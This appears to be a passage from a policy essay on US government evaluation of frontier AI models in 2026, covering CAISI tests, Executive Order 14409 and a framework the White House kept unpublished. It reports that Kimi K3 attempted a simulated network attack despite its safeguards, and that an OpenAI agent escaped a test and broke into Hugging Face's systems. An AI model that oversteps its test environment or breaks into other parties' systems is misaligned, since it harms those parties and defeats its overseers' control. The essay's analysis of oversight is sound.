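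UK AISI and CAISI also gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but noted that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

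For this comparison, the testers used American models with some safeguards switched off to measure the most each model could do. Ordinary customers cannot get such versions, so the test depended on the companies' cooperation.

### Agreements with developers

That cooperation rests on voluntary agreements. The institute signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Their central term, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that NIST would receive access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that the agreements left out some frontier companies and did not require anyone to publish the test results. CAISI later signed agreements with other major developers.

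The Commission's report contains nothing like the agreements under which companies give government testers access to their AI systems. The commissioners expected an agency to get access to a system by buying it, and to write its testing terms into the contract. The agreements cover products that the government may never buy, and a company can decline to sign one.

A favorable test did not protect Anthropic from other parts of the government. In June 2026 it released a model called Fable 5 after testing it with the government. According to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said officials had approved the release. The Commerce Department then wrote to Anthropic and restricted its models, using powers it had not used before. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required the company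 to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies have less reason to volunteer for tests if the government can still restrict a model that passes. But the episode shows that officials already had some power to stop a model, even though testing was voluntary.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 tests

On June 2, 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required the Treasury, the NSA, and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a testing program within 60 days. They had to consult NIST, but it did not share the lead.

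The agencies first develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on will qualify, and the director of the NSA decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access so that they can repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the model.

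The government cannot refuse permission at any stage. The order states that it does not authorize any compulsory license or clearance for new models. But that limit applies only to the section on frontier models, and the order does not change agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still act against Anthropic.

The length of the review was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft gave the government 90 days and that some in industry wanted 14. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

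The order directs the NSA to maintain its benchmark whether or not companies take part, and the agency could presumably test any model once it is on sale. In that sense, companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system, as Breaking Defense (2026) wrote, but the order does not give the NSA power to demand an unreleased model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial AI "significant" and warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary steps as expected.

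The voluntary tests that the administration announced on August 3 belong to this program. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials had settled the details of tests to measure the hacking ability of the most advanced American models. A White House official told Axios the same day that "the voluntary framework outlined in the June 2nd executive order" had been ready by the August 1 deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official did not tell Reuters which measures the tests would use or how the government would report the results.

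CAISI has a smaller part in the program than it had in 2024. Reuters described it as playing a role in the framework for testing models before deployment, and CAISI lists leading unclassified evaluations among its duties. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the order mainly changed who was in charge of testing.

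### The unpublished framework

The White House did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on August 4 that only participating companies would learn the details. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials presented the final version at a meeting but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so they had to rely on memory. Axios also reported that companies had sent back corrections to a draft, while Semafor reported that leading companies had not seen the details before the meeting. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen the draft but not the final text.

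CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. Smaller AI companies had already objected. A developer that officials have not briefed cannot easily decide whether to take part, and companies that join early may gain an advantage. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described critics' fear that the government was "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". Axios found that the final version had no process for companies to publicly report harm their models caused before release, although OpenAI had disclosed in July that one of its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

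The administration has said little in reply. Officials confirmed that the framework was complete, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether it would release the text. The administration's reasoning was clearer in June, when officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, attributed the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

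There is good reason to keep the benchmark's questions and the most alarming results secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, and a detailed account of a successful attack would help attackers. There is less reason to hide how long a review takes, how a company becomes a trusted partner, or what happens when two agencies disagree, because publishing those rules would not help anyone break into a network.

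The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would leave the benchmark classified and the final decision with the government, but it objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centers with security clearances, such as those run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers already work for the Defense Department and do not depend on AI companies for funding. However, an extra check would take time, and the whole review lasts 30 days at most.

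In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd had made a more modest request, asking the White House in a letter to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. He praised the NSA's expertise and argued that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's findings, including its warnings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

### The center under its new name

CAISI's latest name, CAISSI, follows an executive order in which President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" across the government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the change at NASA. The new name does not mean that the center now tests only machines more capable than people.

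Control of the center began moving toward the White House earlier. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months before, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it: science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had prompted the plan to move three of the center's officials closer to the president's staff.

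ABC News reported in November that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, and both could happen. The Commission had wanted outside test centers partly so that the people who judged a system would not answer to the people who wanted to use it. The new arrangement offers less of that separation than NIST did.

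The center still publishes some evaluations, despite reports that it had stopped. NIST lists the July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which came after the June pause, and an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. Some subjects have disappeared, however. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained in August that the center no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though the AI Action Plan required it to study them. In the same letter, *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), he asked why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

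NIST's newest guidance includes advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. It also includes a draft guide, open for public comment until February 22, 2027, to measuring "uplift", the amount by which a model improves someone's ability to do a task. Uplift studies resemble the Commission's tests of people working with machines, but AI companies and the British institute were running them before NIST wrote its guide.

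### The Commission's framing or a response to events

The new program has much in common with the Commission's outlook. Security agencies lead it, and it presents AI as a source of national strength in competition with China. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of giving systems human values, to protecting AI and the country from attack. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order is even closer to the Commission's outlook in 2021. It directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

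The order provides for testing private models' ability to carry out attacks, whereas the Commission wanted to know whether the government's own systems would work. The order does not cite the Commission or reuse its proposals, and it relies on offices newer than the Commission. The NSA's AI Security Center, which the June memorandum names, dates from 2023. Biden's 2024 memorandum is a closer precedent for the order, because it had already assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA.

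Recent events explain the order better. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), points to models that can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability and given it to selected organizations to look for weaknesses. The order's trusted partners would do much the same. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public only in July, so they cannot have prompted the order, though they made the August tests more urgent.
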